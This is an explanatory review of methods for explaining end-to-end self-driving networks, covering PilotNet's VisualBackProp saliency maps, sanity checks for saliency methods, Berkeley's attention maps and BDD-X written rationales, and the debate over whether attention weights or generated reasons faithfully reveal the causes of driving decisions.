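# Explaining end-to-end driving networks: saliency maps, probes, scene edits and written rationales, and whether they reveal the causes of driving decisions

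## What an end-to-end driving network is and what an explanation of it should show

An end-to-end driving network is a neural network that turns sensor input, usually camera images, into a steering command or a planned path for a car. Engineers train it as a whole on examples of driving and write no rules for what it should do at a red light or behind a parked van, so when the car brakes for no visible reason, they can't look up a rule that explains it. Since 2016 researchers have tried many ways to find out why such networks drive as they do.

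The older design uses separate modules. A perception module finds vehicles, people and lane lines, a prediction module estimates where they will move, and a planning module picks a path. Each module passes the next a list that a person can read. If the car hits a cyclist, an engineer can check whether perception missed the cyclist or the planner failed to use a correct detection.

Modular driving systems can lose information when one module passes its output to the next. If a perception module reports only "pedestrian, 12 metres, standing", later modules cannot recover the fact that the pedestrian is staring at a phone. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists lost information and accumulating errors among the risks of building modules in isolation. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perception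 module can also score well on detection measures that matter little for planning. End-to-end training optimises every step for the final driving output.

An end-to-end network also lacks the readable lists. Between image and output it has only latent features, the numbers it computes on the way. Anyone with access to the network can print these numbers, but it is hard to tell what they stand for, because in the simplest designs the driver's steering is the only training signal and nothing ties a given number to a lane line or a cyclist. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) intended the early layers of their network to extract features and the later layers to steer, but conceded in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* that end-to-end training allows no clean break between the two. Failures are hard to locate for the same reason.

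### Three generations

PilotNet, as later papers call the network that Bojarski and colleagues built at the chip company NVIDIA, is the model for the steering generation. It takes the image from one front camera and outputs the inverse of the turning radius, which is 0 for a straight road and 0.02 for a curve with a 50-metre radius. It has about 250,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and its makers had collected about 72 hours of driving data.

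Planners with a bird's-eye-view representation came next. They merge images from several cameras into a grid that shows the road from above, and they output a path as a series of points for the car to follow. UniAD, by Hu and colleagues, tracks other road users, maps the lanes, forecasts motion and predicts which areas will be occupied, all in the same network as the planner. These intermediate outputs make UniAD easier to inspect than a steering network. But the planner also uses the grid's latent features directly, so a correct box around a cyclist does not prove that the cyclist shaped the path.

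A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in images and text and outputs a driving path, often with a rationale, which is a plain-language reason for the action. The rationale may be one sentence ("slow down, a pedestrian is entering the crossing") or a longer chain of steps. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes several routes from text to path. One model generates the path as a continuation of the text sequence, while another gives its planner a learned vector instead of the written words.

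The generations overlap. *VLA与端到端博弈再起，自动驾驶又行至十字路口？* (August 2026), an article in the Chinese motor-trade paper 中国汽车报, reported that popular new cars included systems both with and without a language component, and described the choice between them as partly a trade-off over explainability. Networks with a language component also do not always drive better. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only network of 68 million parameters, small compared with a language model, that finished ahead of NVIDIA's VLAs Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the simulator AlpaSim.

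### Learning from recordings, and testing against them

Most of these systems learn by imitation. Engineers record human drivers, show the network the same images, and adjust its parameters until its output comes close to what the driver did. Bojarski and colleagues minimised the mean squared difference between the network's steering and the driver's. Training data costs little because recordings are plentiful. Wang (2026), in *DriveZero*, still describes imitation as the basis of most end-to-end systems, although Wang's own system learns to drive by trial and error in simulation.

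Good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of recovering from a drift. If a network trained to imitate them steers slightly wrong, it soon receives images unlike those in its training data, and its next error is likely to be larger. Bojarski and colleagues addressed this by adding artificially shifted and rotated images to the training data, each paired with steering that would return the car to its lane position within two seconds.

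A recording also contains the driver's actions but not the reasons for them. A network trained on it can learn to rely on anything in the input that regularly accompanies an action instead of on the action's cause, which researchers call causal confusion. This is still a problem. KE:SAI's training recipe, for example, includes a remedy for the copycat problem, the tendency of an imitating network to repeat the driver's previous action.

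Whether such faults are found depends on how the network is tested. An open-loop test compares the planned path with a recorded one, usually by average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between matching points of the two paths. Suppose the recorded car drove straight ahead, and the planned path covers the same forward distance but lies 0.3 metres to the left after one second and 0.9 metres to the left after two. The ADE is (0.3 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.6 metres. A path that deviates equally far to the right also has an ADE of 0.6 metres, even if there is a parked lorry on the right and an empty lane on the left.

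A closed-loop test lets the network drive, in a simulator or on a road. Each output changes the next input, so small errors can grow. Guan and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop tests to the situations in which they score the network, which come from the expert's driving in an open-loop test and from the network's own driving in a closed-loop test. Closed-loop results also have limits, since they depend on how well the simulator resembles a road and on the controller that turns a path into steering and braking. Some benchmarks fall between the two types, scoring the planned path for safety and progress on real recordings while the other cars move as recorded.

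### Plausible and faithful

A driving score, however good, does not explain any particular action. The most useful distinction for judging explanations comes from research on language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Plausible but unfaithful explanations are dangerous because people act on them.

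Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness. People who understand the model would not need the explanation, and people who do not understand it can only judge whether the explanation resembles what they would have said. Measuring whether users perform better with the explanation does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. The driving counterpart would be a VLA that writes fluent reasons in easy scenes and muddled ones in hard scenes. A passenger could learn to be wary when the reasons were muddled, even if every reason were false.

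Correlation is no better a test, because if two things nearly always occur together in the data, an explanation that names the wrong one will match the network's behaviour nearly as well as one that names the right one. More data of the same kind will not separate them. An intervention can, because it changes one thing (an object, a latent feature, a sentence) while holding everything else fixed, including whatever usually occurs with it. The experimenter then measures the change in the output. Networks suit this kind of experiment far better than human drivers do, since the same frame can go through the same network repeatedly with a single detail altered. Jacovi and Goldberg describe one version, called erasure, in which deleting the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest should change the output, while deleting the lowest-ranked parts should hardly change it.

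They also argue for asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find a case where it fails.

The attempts to explain driving networks make different sorts of claim:

- A saliency map marks the input pixels that a method scores as important to the output.
- An attention map shows the weights that a network's own attention layer gives to parts of its input.
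- Recordings of where human drivers look serve as a yardstick for such maps.
- A scene edit is an intervention on the camera images, such as removing a vehicle.
- A linear probe is a simple linear classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact from a frozen network's latent features.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites latent features as a few active units from a large set, each meant to stand for one concept.
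- A rationale gives the reason in the model's own written words.

Only the scene edit is an intervention in itself. The others offer a candidate cause, and it takes an intervention to check it.

### A planner that brakes for its own brake lamp

An invented planner shows how different the tests' results can be. Let b be 1 if the car's own brake lamp was already lit, let h be 1 if there is a hazard ahead, and let each be 0 otherwise. The planner brakes at 4b + 0.5h metres per second squared (m/s²). It learned from a driver who braked at 4.5 m/s² for every hazard and never otherwise. The lamp responds to the driver's braking after a short delay, so b and h differ only when a hazard has just appeared or just gone, which happens in 20 of 1,000 training frames.

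| Brake lamp | Hazard | Frames | Driver's braking (m/s²) | Planner's braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unlit | no | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| lit | yes | 180 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| unlit | yes | 10 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| lit | no | 10 | 0 | 4.0 |

On the recordings the planner looks excellent. It matches the driver exactly in 980 frames and is off by 4.0 m/s² in the other 20, a mean error of 0.08 m/s². A probe given only b that reports a hazard whenever the lamp is lit is right in 98% of frames, and a researcher could easily take that as proof that the planner detects hazards and acts on them. Few passengers would object to the rationale "I brake for the hazard", because there is a hazard in 180 of the 190 frames in which the planner brakes hard.

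In a frame with the lamp lit and a hazard ahead, the braking is 4.5. Removing only the hazard lowers it to 4.0, while switching off only the lamp lowers it to 0.5. The rationale is not wholly false, because the hazard it names does affect the planner, but the hazard accounts for only one ninth of the braking.

The difference matters most when the planner controls the car. When a new hazard appears with the lamp unlit, the planner brakes at 0.5 m/s². If the lamp lights only when braking exceeds 1 m/s², it stays dark and the planner keeps braking gently. From 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the car then needs 225 metres to stop, where the human driver needed 25. This failure doesn't show up in the recordings, because there the driver's own braking lights the lamp a moment later and the planner's output jumps to 4.5 m/s².

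Manalu and colleagues observe that a written rationale such as "slowing for a pedestrian" implies both that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of it. Editing the rationale while keeping the images the same tests the first claim, and removing the pedestrian from the images tests the second. The invented planner would fail the first test because its formula has no term for the rationale.

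Interventions can mislead too. Suppose a second planner brakes at 4.5 m/s² if the lamp is lit, a hazard is present, or both. In a frame with both, removing only the hazard or switching off only the lamp changes nothing, so someone who tried each edit once would conclude that neither matters. Erasure tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg state but decline to endorse. It holds for the sum 4b + 0.5h but fails for the second planner, where removing the hazard changes the braking only if the lamp is off.

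## NVIDIA's PilotNet and its saliency maps

PilotNet is a good first case because one NVIDIA team built the network, devised a method for drawing its saliency maps, and checked the maps with an intervention.

PilotNet has nine layers. The first normalises the camera image, which arrives as one brightness channel and two colour channels. The next five are convolutional layers, which slide small filters across their input and record how strongly each place responds to each filter. The grid of responses to one filter is a feature map. The filters in the first three convolutional layers cover 5 by 5 cells and move two cells at a time, so each layer roughly halves the resolution. Those in the last two cover 3 by 3 cells. The final three layers are fully connected, meaning every unit receives every number from the layer before, and they turn the last feature maps into one steering value.

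Bojarski and colleagues trained the network only on frames in which the driver was staying in a lane, and included extra frames of curves to counter a bias towards driving straight. In their simulator, they recorded an intervention whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, and counted each one as six seconds without autonomy, so ten interventions in 600 seconds gave 90% autonomy. On a typical road trip from their New Jersey office, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns.

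None of this showed what the network used to steer. The team's first evidence came from the network's early feature maps for two images. The maps traced the outline of the road in an image of an unpaved road and contained mostly noise in an image of a forest. So the early layers responded to road edges, but the later layers might have made little use of them.

### How VisualBackProp draws a map

Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, proposed a method fast enough to run in the car. Deep feature maps should contain mostly what matters for the output, but they are coarse. Shallow ones are sharp but full of irrelevant detail. VisualBackProp combines them:

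1. In each convolutional layer, average all the feature maps into one grid.
2. Scale the deepest averaged grid up to the size of the grid in the layer below, spreading each value over the cells that fed it.
3. Multiply the two grids cell by cell.
4. Scale the product up to the next layer down, multiply again, and repeat until the grid is the size of the image.
5. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

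An invented network has two convolutional layers. The deeper layer has two 2-by-2 feature maps: map A, with rows (0, 4) and (0, 2), and map B, with rows (0, 2) and (2, 0). Their average has rows (0, 3) and (1, 1). The layer below has a 4-by-4 grid, so each averaged value spreads over a block of four cells.

| Row | Deep grid, scaled up | Layer below, averaged | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 3 3 | 4 0 0 2 | 0 0 0 6 |
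| 2 | 0 0 3 3 | 4 0 0 2 | 0 0 0 6 |
| 3 | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 2 0 | 0 0 2 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |

The 4s at the top left, perhaps a tree trunk, become 0s because the deep layer has a 0 there. The 2s at the top right, perhaps a piece of lane line, become 6s. After the map is finally scaled up to image size and divided by 6, the lane line has the value 1 and the two fainter spots have 0.33 and 0.17.

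Computing each saliency map took 2.0 milliseconds on a laptop graphics chip, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes the output's value back through the network. The team compared the two sets of maps by eye and said there was no standard measure of their quality.

The method gave reassuring pictures for PilotNet. The maps in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) highlight lane lines, the lower parts of parked cars on a street without markings, and the grass at the edge of a road, but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. One map highlights a half-hidden construction vehicle of a type that, as far as the team knew, never appeared in the training data.

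### Shifting the highlighted pixels

The 2017 paper also reports an experiment in which the team marked every pixel whose map value exceeded a threshold and expanded the marked regions by 30 pixels, a distance chosen by trial. They then shifted only these salient regions, only the remaining background, or the whole image sideways, and recorded the median change in PilotNet's steering over 200 images. Shifting the salient regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

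This experiment is an intervention, which makes it better evidence than the saliency maps. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) took it as confirmation that the highlighted regions are relevant. A response to shifting the whole image was expected, because the team had trained PilotNet on shifted images paired with corrective steering, but the experiment also showed that shifting only the salient regions produced most of that response.

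The shifted regions may have covered much of the image. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the input size of early versions as 209 by 65 pixels. At that size, expanding a single marked pixel by 30 pixels in every direction produces a patch 61 pixels tall, nearly the full height of the image. Two lane lines expanded this way would leave little background apart from the corners. The 2017 paper gives no figure for the area, and the team did not shift randomly chosen regions of the same size for comparison, so part of the effect could come simply from moving most of the road.

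The test also moves all the salient regions together, so it cannot separate the effect of a lane line from that of a parked car beside it. Its result is a median over 200 images, which does not show that the map for any one frame is accurate. Cutting out a region and sliding it sideways also leaves seams that no camera would record. *What Do They See?* (2026) raises the same concern about artificial masks, which can give a network evidence unlike anything in its training data. Later researchers removed whole vehicles from the scene instead.

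### The layers that the map leaves out

VisualBackProp reads only the convolutional layers. The three fully connected layers, which turn features into steering, play no part in any of its steps.

The mathematics in the 2016 paper stops at the same point. It defines how much a pixel contributes to the last convolutional layer by following every path from the pixel to that layer, multiplying along each path and adding up the paths:

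contribution = pixel value × Σ over paths of Π [a / (a + b)] · w

Here *a* is the activation of each neuron on the path, *b* its bias (a fixed threshold) and *w* the weight of the connection. The team proved that VisualBackProp computes, up to a constant,

map value = pixel value × Σ over paths of Π a

This formula omits the weights. The team argued that the difference is small when the filters are small, but left open whether the formulas with and without weights rank pixels in the same order. Activations in these networks are never negative, so without the signs of the weights, the map cannot distinguish a feature that strengthens a later response from one that suppresses it.

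The invented network shows what can go wrong after the last convolutional layer. Suppose its steering output is 0.005 times the sum of the bottom rows of maps A and B. That sum is 4, so the output is 0.02, a curve with a 50-metre radius. The top right cell has no effect on the steering, so erasing the lane line there would not change the output, yet the saliency map is brightest there.

Training is unlikely to produce such a network, because it adjusts the filters and the steering layers together, and filters that never help the steering are unlikely to develop strong responses to lane lines. This is a reason to expect the maps to be useful on average, as they were in the shift experiment, but it doesn't guarantee a useful map for a given frame, such as the one before a crash.

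*Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) describes a fix, tested on a self-driving wheelchair, that extends the method back through the fully connected layers. In one scene, the original map highlighted an entire shelf on the right, while the extended map highlighted only the shelf's upper right part. The extended map was also slightly blurrier, and the results were again evaluated by eye.

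### A network that cheated

NVIDIA kept the saliency map on the monitor in its test cars, and the 2020 retrospective recommends visualisation for finding hidden bugs. The retrospective also describes a fault that the team found by other means.

In mid-2019, new versions of PilotNet kept improving in NVIDIA's simulator while their driving on real roads became less stable. The simulator replayed recorded video and warped each frame to show the view from the simulated car's position. The warping treated the world as flat, so it distorted lampposts and other upright objects. The problem came to light when someone accidentally included recordings of lane changes in the tests, and networks trained only for lane keeping performed the lane changes perfectly. They had learned to steer by the distortions, which revealed where the human driver had been.

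To measure the fault, Bojarski and colleagues drove the same highway lane twice, once near its left edge and once near its right, and let the network drive in simulations built from each recording. A network that steers by the road should end up in the centre of the lane both times. The score is the distance between the network's two paths as a percentage of the distance between the human's, so 0% means the choice of recording made no difference. Networks with the fault often scored above 50%. When the team trained on hand-labelled lane centres instead of the driver's own path, scores fell below 5% and the cars drove well on the road.

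A saliency map is poorly suited to catching such a fault. A highlight on a kerb looks the same whether the network is using the kerb's position or the way the warping has bent it. Some of the distortions were also too subtle for people to see.

### Maps that survive a scrambled network

Most other saliency methods start from the network's output, so they take the later layers into account. They use the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. The simplest map shows the gradient for each pixel.

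Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the output with respect to that map's cells, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. If steering depended only on map A in the invented network, Grad-CAM would give map B a weight of zero, while VisualBackProp would still average both maps.

Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a straight line from a blank baseline image to the real image, then multiplies that average by the difference between the images. This helps when an output has levelled off. Suppose the output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 3 the gradient is 0, as if x did not matter. Between 0 and 3 the gradient is 1 for a third of the distance, so integrated gradients assigns x the value 3 × 1/3 = 1, the whole output.

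A fourth method, Guided Backprop, discards negative gradients on the way back through the network and yields cleaner pictures.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They took trained image classifiers, replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output, and redrew the maps. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that there was no real relationship between image and label to learn. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so those methods passed. Maps from Guided Backprop, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, hardly changed even when the whole network was random.

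Integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of its values became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the map still showed the outline of the photographed bird, and a viewer could easily mistake it for the explanation of a working network. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie and Zhang (2018) trace the clean look of Guided Backprop's maps to its handling of negative gradients and to the local connections of convolutional networks. They also report that the maps stay almost the same whichever class they are meant to explain.

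*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) responded with a new method. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected to the test itself. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, the maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight the digit, because nothing else is there. So they built tasks where the region to highlight was known and an untrained network's map would not single it out by accident. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld agreed that a map should depend on the network, but concluded that the test may be too weak to show which methods are better.

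Their objection matters for driving because lane lines and kerbs are sharp edges, which an edge detector would also mark. A map that highlights them is therefore weak evidence that the network learned anything. PilotNet's map also leaves a crosswalk line dark, which is stronger evidence because an edge detector would have marked it. Adebayo and colleagues did not test VisualBackProp, but part of their result applies to it because it builds its map from the convolutional layers alone. Scrambling PilotNet's three fully connected layers would ruin the steering but leave the map unchanged.

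### Saliency maps on recent driving networks

Developers still use saliency maps much as NVIDIA did in 2016. *FlowAD* (2026) presents Grad-CAM images as evidence that a new module makes a planner focus on critical objects. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the path planned by a VLA and treats a highlight around a road user at the front left as a possible extra cue. It calls the comparison qualitative and notes that few evaluations of driving VLAs have used such maps.

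In a stricter test, described in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) planted a known cause in a steering network and checked whether a saliency map would show it. They retrained one copy of the network to steer by the brightness of a small patch in the top left corner of the image. Its steering had a correlation of 0.99 with the patch's brightness and barely changed with the road. They gave another copy patches that carried no information, so it had to keep using the road. To make a map, they searched for a small change to the image that would shift the steering by a set amount, then marked the pixels that changed.

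On 60 new frames, the saliency map of the patch-reading copy put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as expected by chance, compared with 0.7 times for the road-reading copy. The map therefore did highlight the planted cause. But the patch covered 4.9% of the frame, so it received only about 17% of the map's weight. The other 83% fell on parts of the image that hardly affected the steering, and an engineer who did not know about the patch would have had to pick it out from among them.

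The same study repeated the scrambling test on the original steering network. With all weights random, the map still had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the map from before scrambling, where 1 means identical pixel ordering. Safaei and colleagues also used two methods, their own and the plain gradient, to score how far a network's evidence shifted between a real image and a synthetic copy of it. The two methods' scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 for a network that marks drivable road, but only 0.13 for the steering network, so which scenes looked suspicious depended largely on the method.

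In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a masking method on planners that use several cameras. The method searches the six camera images for regions that are enough to reproduce the planned path and whose removal changes it most. They then erased regions in ranked order and measured how much of the original plan remained, so lower scores are better. On UniAD their method scored 0.154, while RISE, which masks regions at random to see which matter, scored 0.340. This does test faithfulness, but leniently, because the search optimises nearly the same quantity that the score measures. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reports that such scores also depend on the size of the masked patches and on what replaces them.

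Yang and colleagues also found that the maps help to predict collisions. Using three measures of how concentrated a map is, they distinguished planned paths that hit something from those that did not with an average score of 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the number and layout of visible objects gave only 0.55 to 0.64. The maps are therefore useful as warnings, but they could be useful without being faithful, like the random highlighter that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined. The warnings would also be slow, since the search takes about 21 minutes for a single UniAD sample.

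## Berkeley's attention maps and written explanations

VisualBackProp and the gradient methods are separate tools for studying a finished network, but Kim and Canny (2017) built the map into the network in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*. Their steering network, developed at the University of California, Berkeley, has an attention layer that multiplies the latent features of each image region by a weight. If the weight is close to zero, the region's features contribute almost nothing to the steering output.

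### From weights to a map

The network begins with PilotNet's five convolutional layers, which turn an image of 80 by 160 pixels into a grid of 10 by 20 cells with 64 numbers in each. A small layer *f* then scores every cell from its features *x* and from *h*, a memory of earlier frames. The softmax function converts the 200 scores into weights:

α_i = exp(f(x_i, h)) / Σ_j exp(f(x_j, h))

The weights are positive and add up to 1. If there were only three cells, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A recurrent network, which carries the memory from frame to frame, takes the weighted features and outputs the inverse turning radius. To draw the attention map, Kim and Canny enlarged the grid of weights eightfold, to the size of the image, and blurred it.

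The data were about 16 hours of recordings, mostly of highway driving on clear days, from the companies Comma.ai and Udacity and from a Hyundai research centre. Adding the attention layer reduced accuracy slightly or not at all. On the Comma.ai test recordings, the mean steering error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, depending on a training setting, compared with 2.54 for the same convolutional layers without attention.

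The attention map is less precise than it looks. Each weight colours a block of 8 by 8 pixels, but with PilotNet's filter sizes, the features behind each weight are computed from a patch of 61 by 61 pixels, three quarters of the image's height. A lane line could therefore be highlighted because of a car 25 pixels away.

### Masking the attended regions

Kim and Canny did not treat the weights as an explanation in themselves. An attention layer has to let through anything that might matter, so that later layers can decide whether it does. Theirs gave weight to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. They therefore added a second stage:

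1. Draw 500 random points from the maps of consecutive frames, with more points where the weights are higher.
2. Group points that lie close together in the image and in time, and discard isolated ones.
3. Draw an outline around each group in each frame.
4. Set all the pixels inside one outline to zero, run the network again, and measure how much worse its steering prediction becomes.
5. Keep only the regions whose masking has an effect.

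In the unfiltered attention maps, 62% of the attended regions had no effect in the Comma.ai recordings, and 58% had none in the Hyundai recordings.

Those percentages depend on how the test works. Kim and Canny do not state how large a loss of accuracy counted as an effect, and because they looked for a loss, a region that made the steering worse could have been classed as irrelevant. They also masked one region at a time, so if the network could steer by either of two lane lines, both could be removed from the map. They did not test regions with little attention.

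*Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports a similar problem in a different kind of planner, Waymo's ChauffeurNet, where adding ordinary attention produced "vague and verbose" maps. It proposes an information bottleneck as a remedy.

### Reasons in words

An attention map can highlight a traffic light, but it can't show that the car slowed because the light was red. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues trained a second network to generate a sentence giving the reason.

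The training data came from paid annotators who knew US driving rules. They watched dashcam videos and were asked to imagine being driving instructors. They marked the start and end of each action, then typed what the driver did in one box and why in another. The dataset, BDD-X, has 6,984 videos of about 40 seconds each, with more than 26,000 annotated actions in 77 hours of driving. The language model inside the planner *VLG-Drive* (2026) learned partly from it.

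The reasons in BDD-X come from annotators, who could only infer what the driver was thinking. Kim and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement with CIDEr, which scores the overlap in wording between two sentences and gives more weight to unusual phrases. When two annotators had described an action in identical words, their reasons scored 201 against each other. A reason taken from a different video with the same action still scored 137. Much of the agreement could therefore come from knowing what the car did, without seeing the road.

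The controller in this system predicts acceleration and change of course, and has its own attention map. Kim and colleagues trained it first, froze it, and then trained the text generator, which receives image features and the controller's two outputs. Unlike the rationales of some later vision-language-action models, the generated sentences cannot affect the driving.

Kim and colleagues call an explanation introspective if it draws on the system's internal state, and a rationalisation if it justifies the behaviour afterwards. They built three versions of the sentence writer:

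- The rationalising version learns its own attention map, with nothing to tie it to the controller's.
- The strongly aligned version receives features that the controller's attention layer has already weighted, so the two share one map.
- The weakly aligned version has its own map, but training penalises it for departing from the controller's.

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of weights lies from another. With *c* for the controller's weights and *g* for the sentence writer's, it is

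penalty = λ Σ_i c_i · log(c_i / g_i)

where λ sets its strength. Suppose the controller gives 0.8 of its attention to a traffic light and 0.2 to the car ahead. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0 if the sentence writer does the same, 0.19 if it divides its attention equally, and 0.83 if it gives 0.2 to the light and 0.8 to the car.

Some tests used a controller that was also trained to attend to fewer regions, which increased its acceleration error from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s². The table gives CIDEr scores comparing the generated reasons with the annotators' reasons, and the share of generated reasons that human judges accepted as correct.

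| Sentence writer | CIDEr, ordinary controller | CIDEr, controller with concentrated attention | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalising | 62.0 | not reported | 64.0% |
| Strongly aligned | 62.2 | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| Weakly aligned | 64.2 | 69.5 | 66.0% |

With the ordinary controller, alignment improved the score by only 0.2 to 2.2 points. The larger leads compare aligned explanation generators paired with the concentrated controller against a rationalising one paired with the ordinary controller, so they may not be due to alignment alone. The human ratings were closer still. Three judges rated 250 clips, and a reason counted as correct if at least two accepted it. Reasons were correct for 165 clips with weak alignment, 160 with rationalisation and 156 with strong alignment, differences that chance could easily produce.

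The version most closely tied to the controller ranked last. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller also attends to places where, say, a stop sign could be but isn't, and that this interferes with generating the sentences. If they are right, making the sentences more faithful to the controller also made them less plausible.

Neither measure could have detected that, because both test only plausibility. Kim and colleagues concede that there is no true record of the controller's reasons to compare the explanations with. In one clip the controller attended to the vehicle in front. The aligned models' explanations cited a slow car ahead, while the rationalising model's cited a right turn. The aligned explanation is more likely to be correct, but the team did not remove the slow car to see whether the controller would speed up. They also did not mask the attended regions, as Kim and Canny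 had, so the explanations may rest on regions that had no effect on the controller.

### The dispute over attention

Meanwhile, researchers in language processing were arguing about whether attention weights explain a network's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that classify texts, mostly recurrent ones that process a text in order and then weight its words. They reasoned that if attention explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

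Neither held consistently. For film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's weight and the effect of deleting the word averaged about 0.3. Shuffling the weights often hardly changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction almost the same. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the predicted score was 0.01 with either set.

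Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation result convincing but objected to the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had set these directly, separately for each text, whereas a trained part of the network computes the real weights. A film review in the data averages 179 words, so many different sets of weights can produce the same single output number. Their existence does not show that any trained network would produce them.

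They proposed four tests of their own:

- They fixed all the weights to be equal. On one news task the F1 score, for which 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention cannot explain much in a task that hardly needs it.
- They retrained the network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For some texts they varied a lot.
- They gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with them and 0.863 with equal weights.
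- They trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions while using different weights. On film reviews it succeeded, with an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. But weights from networks trained this way were poor guides for the simpler network, which scored 0.700 with one such set.

Jain and Wallace's experiments show that a map of attention weights doesn't prove why a network made its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments show that learned weights carry information about which words matter, but that two networks can make nearly the same predictions with quite different maps. They concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" should be cautious.

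*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions whether attention should be used as an explanation at all, since saliency methods are designed to score the importance of inputs. Switching to saliency methods would only partly solve the problem for driving, given how much they disagreed on the same steering network.

Both 2019 studies concentrated on recurrent text classifiers, so their numbers do not carry over to driving networks, but the weakness that Jain and Wallace suspected applies there too. In a recurrent network, each word's features already contain information from other words, so the weight on a position does not apply to that word alone. Kim and Canny's cells have the same problem because each one covers a wide patch of the image.

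### Attention in transformer planners

Most recent planners contain transformers, networks of attention layers in which every element of the input can draw on every other. These layers produce attention maps as they run, and developers often publish them. *MOJITO* (2026) presents maps from successive layers as validation that its planner adapts to the driving context. *Latent-WAM* (2026) treats a match between attention and driving intent as confirmation that the model has learned to select what matters. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (2026) computes a score from the maps, Attention Mass, to compare how strongly models attend to objects critical in traffic. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) is more careful, and labels its maps as "spatial reading patterns rather than causal contributions".

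*VLG-Drive* includes an intervention on its planner's input, a grid of latent features computed from three cameras. In a small test of 12 scenes, replacing the 5% of cells that received the most attention with an average cell moved the planned points by 0.717 metres on average. Replacing equally many random cells moved them by 0.066 metres, and replacing the 5% that received the least attention moved them by 0.0009 metres.

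Part of that gap arises because the planner multiplies each cell by its attention weight, so a cell with almost no weight can hardly affect the plan. The cells also come partly from the last layer of a vision-language model, which has already mixed information between image regions. The test therefore shows that the planner depends on the cells it attends to, but not which cars or kerbs it depends on. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) gets closer to testing the effect of single road users by raising a VLA's attention to one chosen vehicle and measuring the change in the path.

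The fullest test of whether attention identifies the important objects concerns PlanT, a planner that takes a list of objects instead of an image. Renz, Chitta and colleagues (*PlanT*, 2022) concluded that its attention weights identify the most relevant objects. They tested this by letting a rule-based driver react only to the object with the highest weight and checking how well it avoided collisions. This shows whether the object mattered for safety, but not whether it influenced PlanT.

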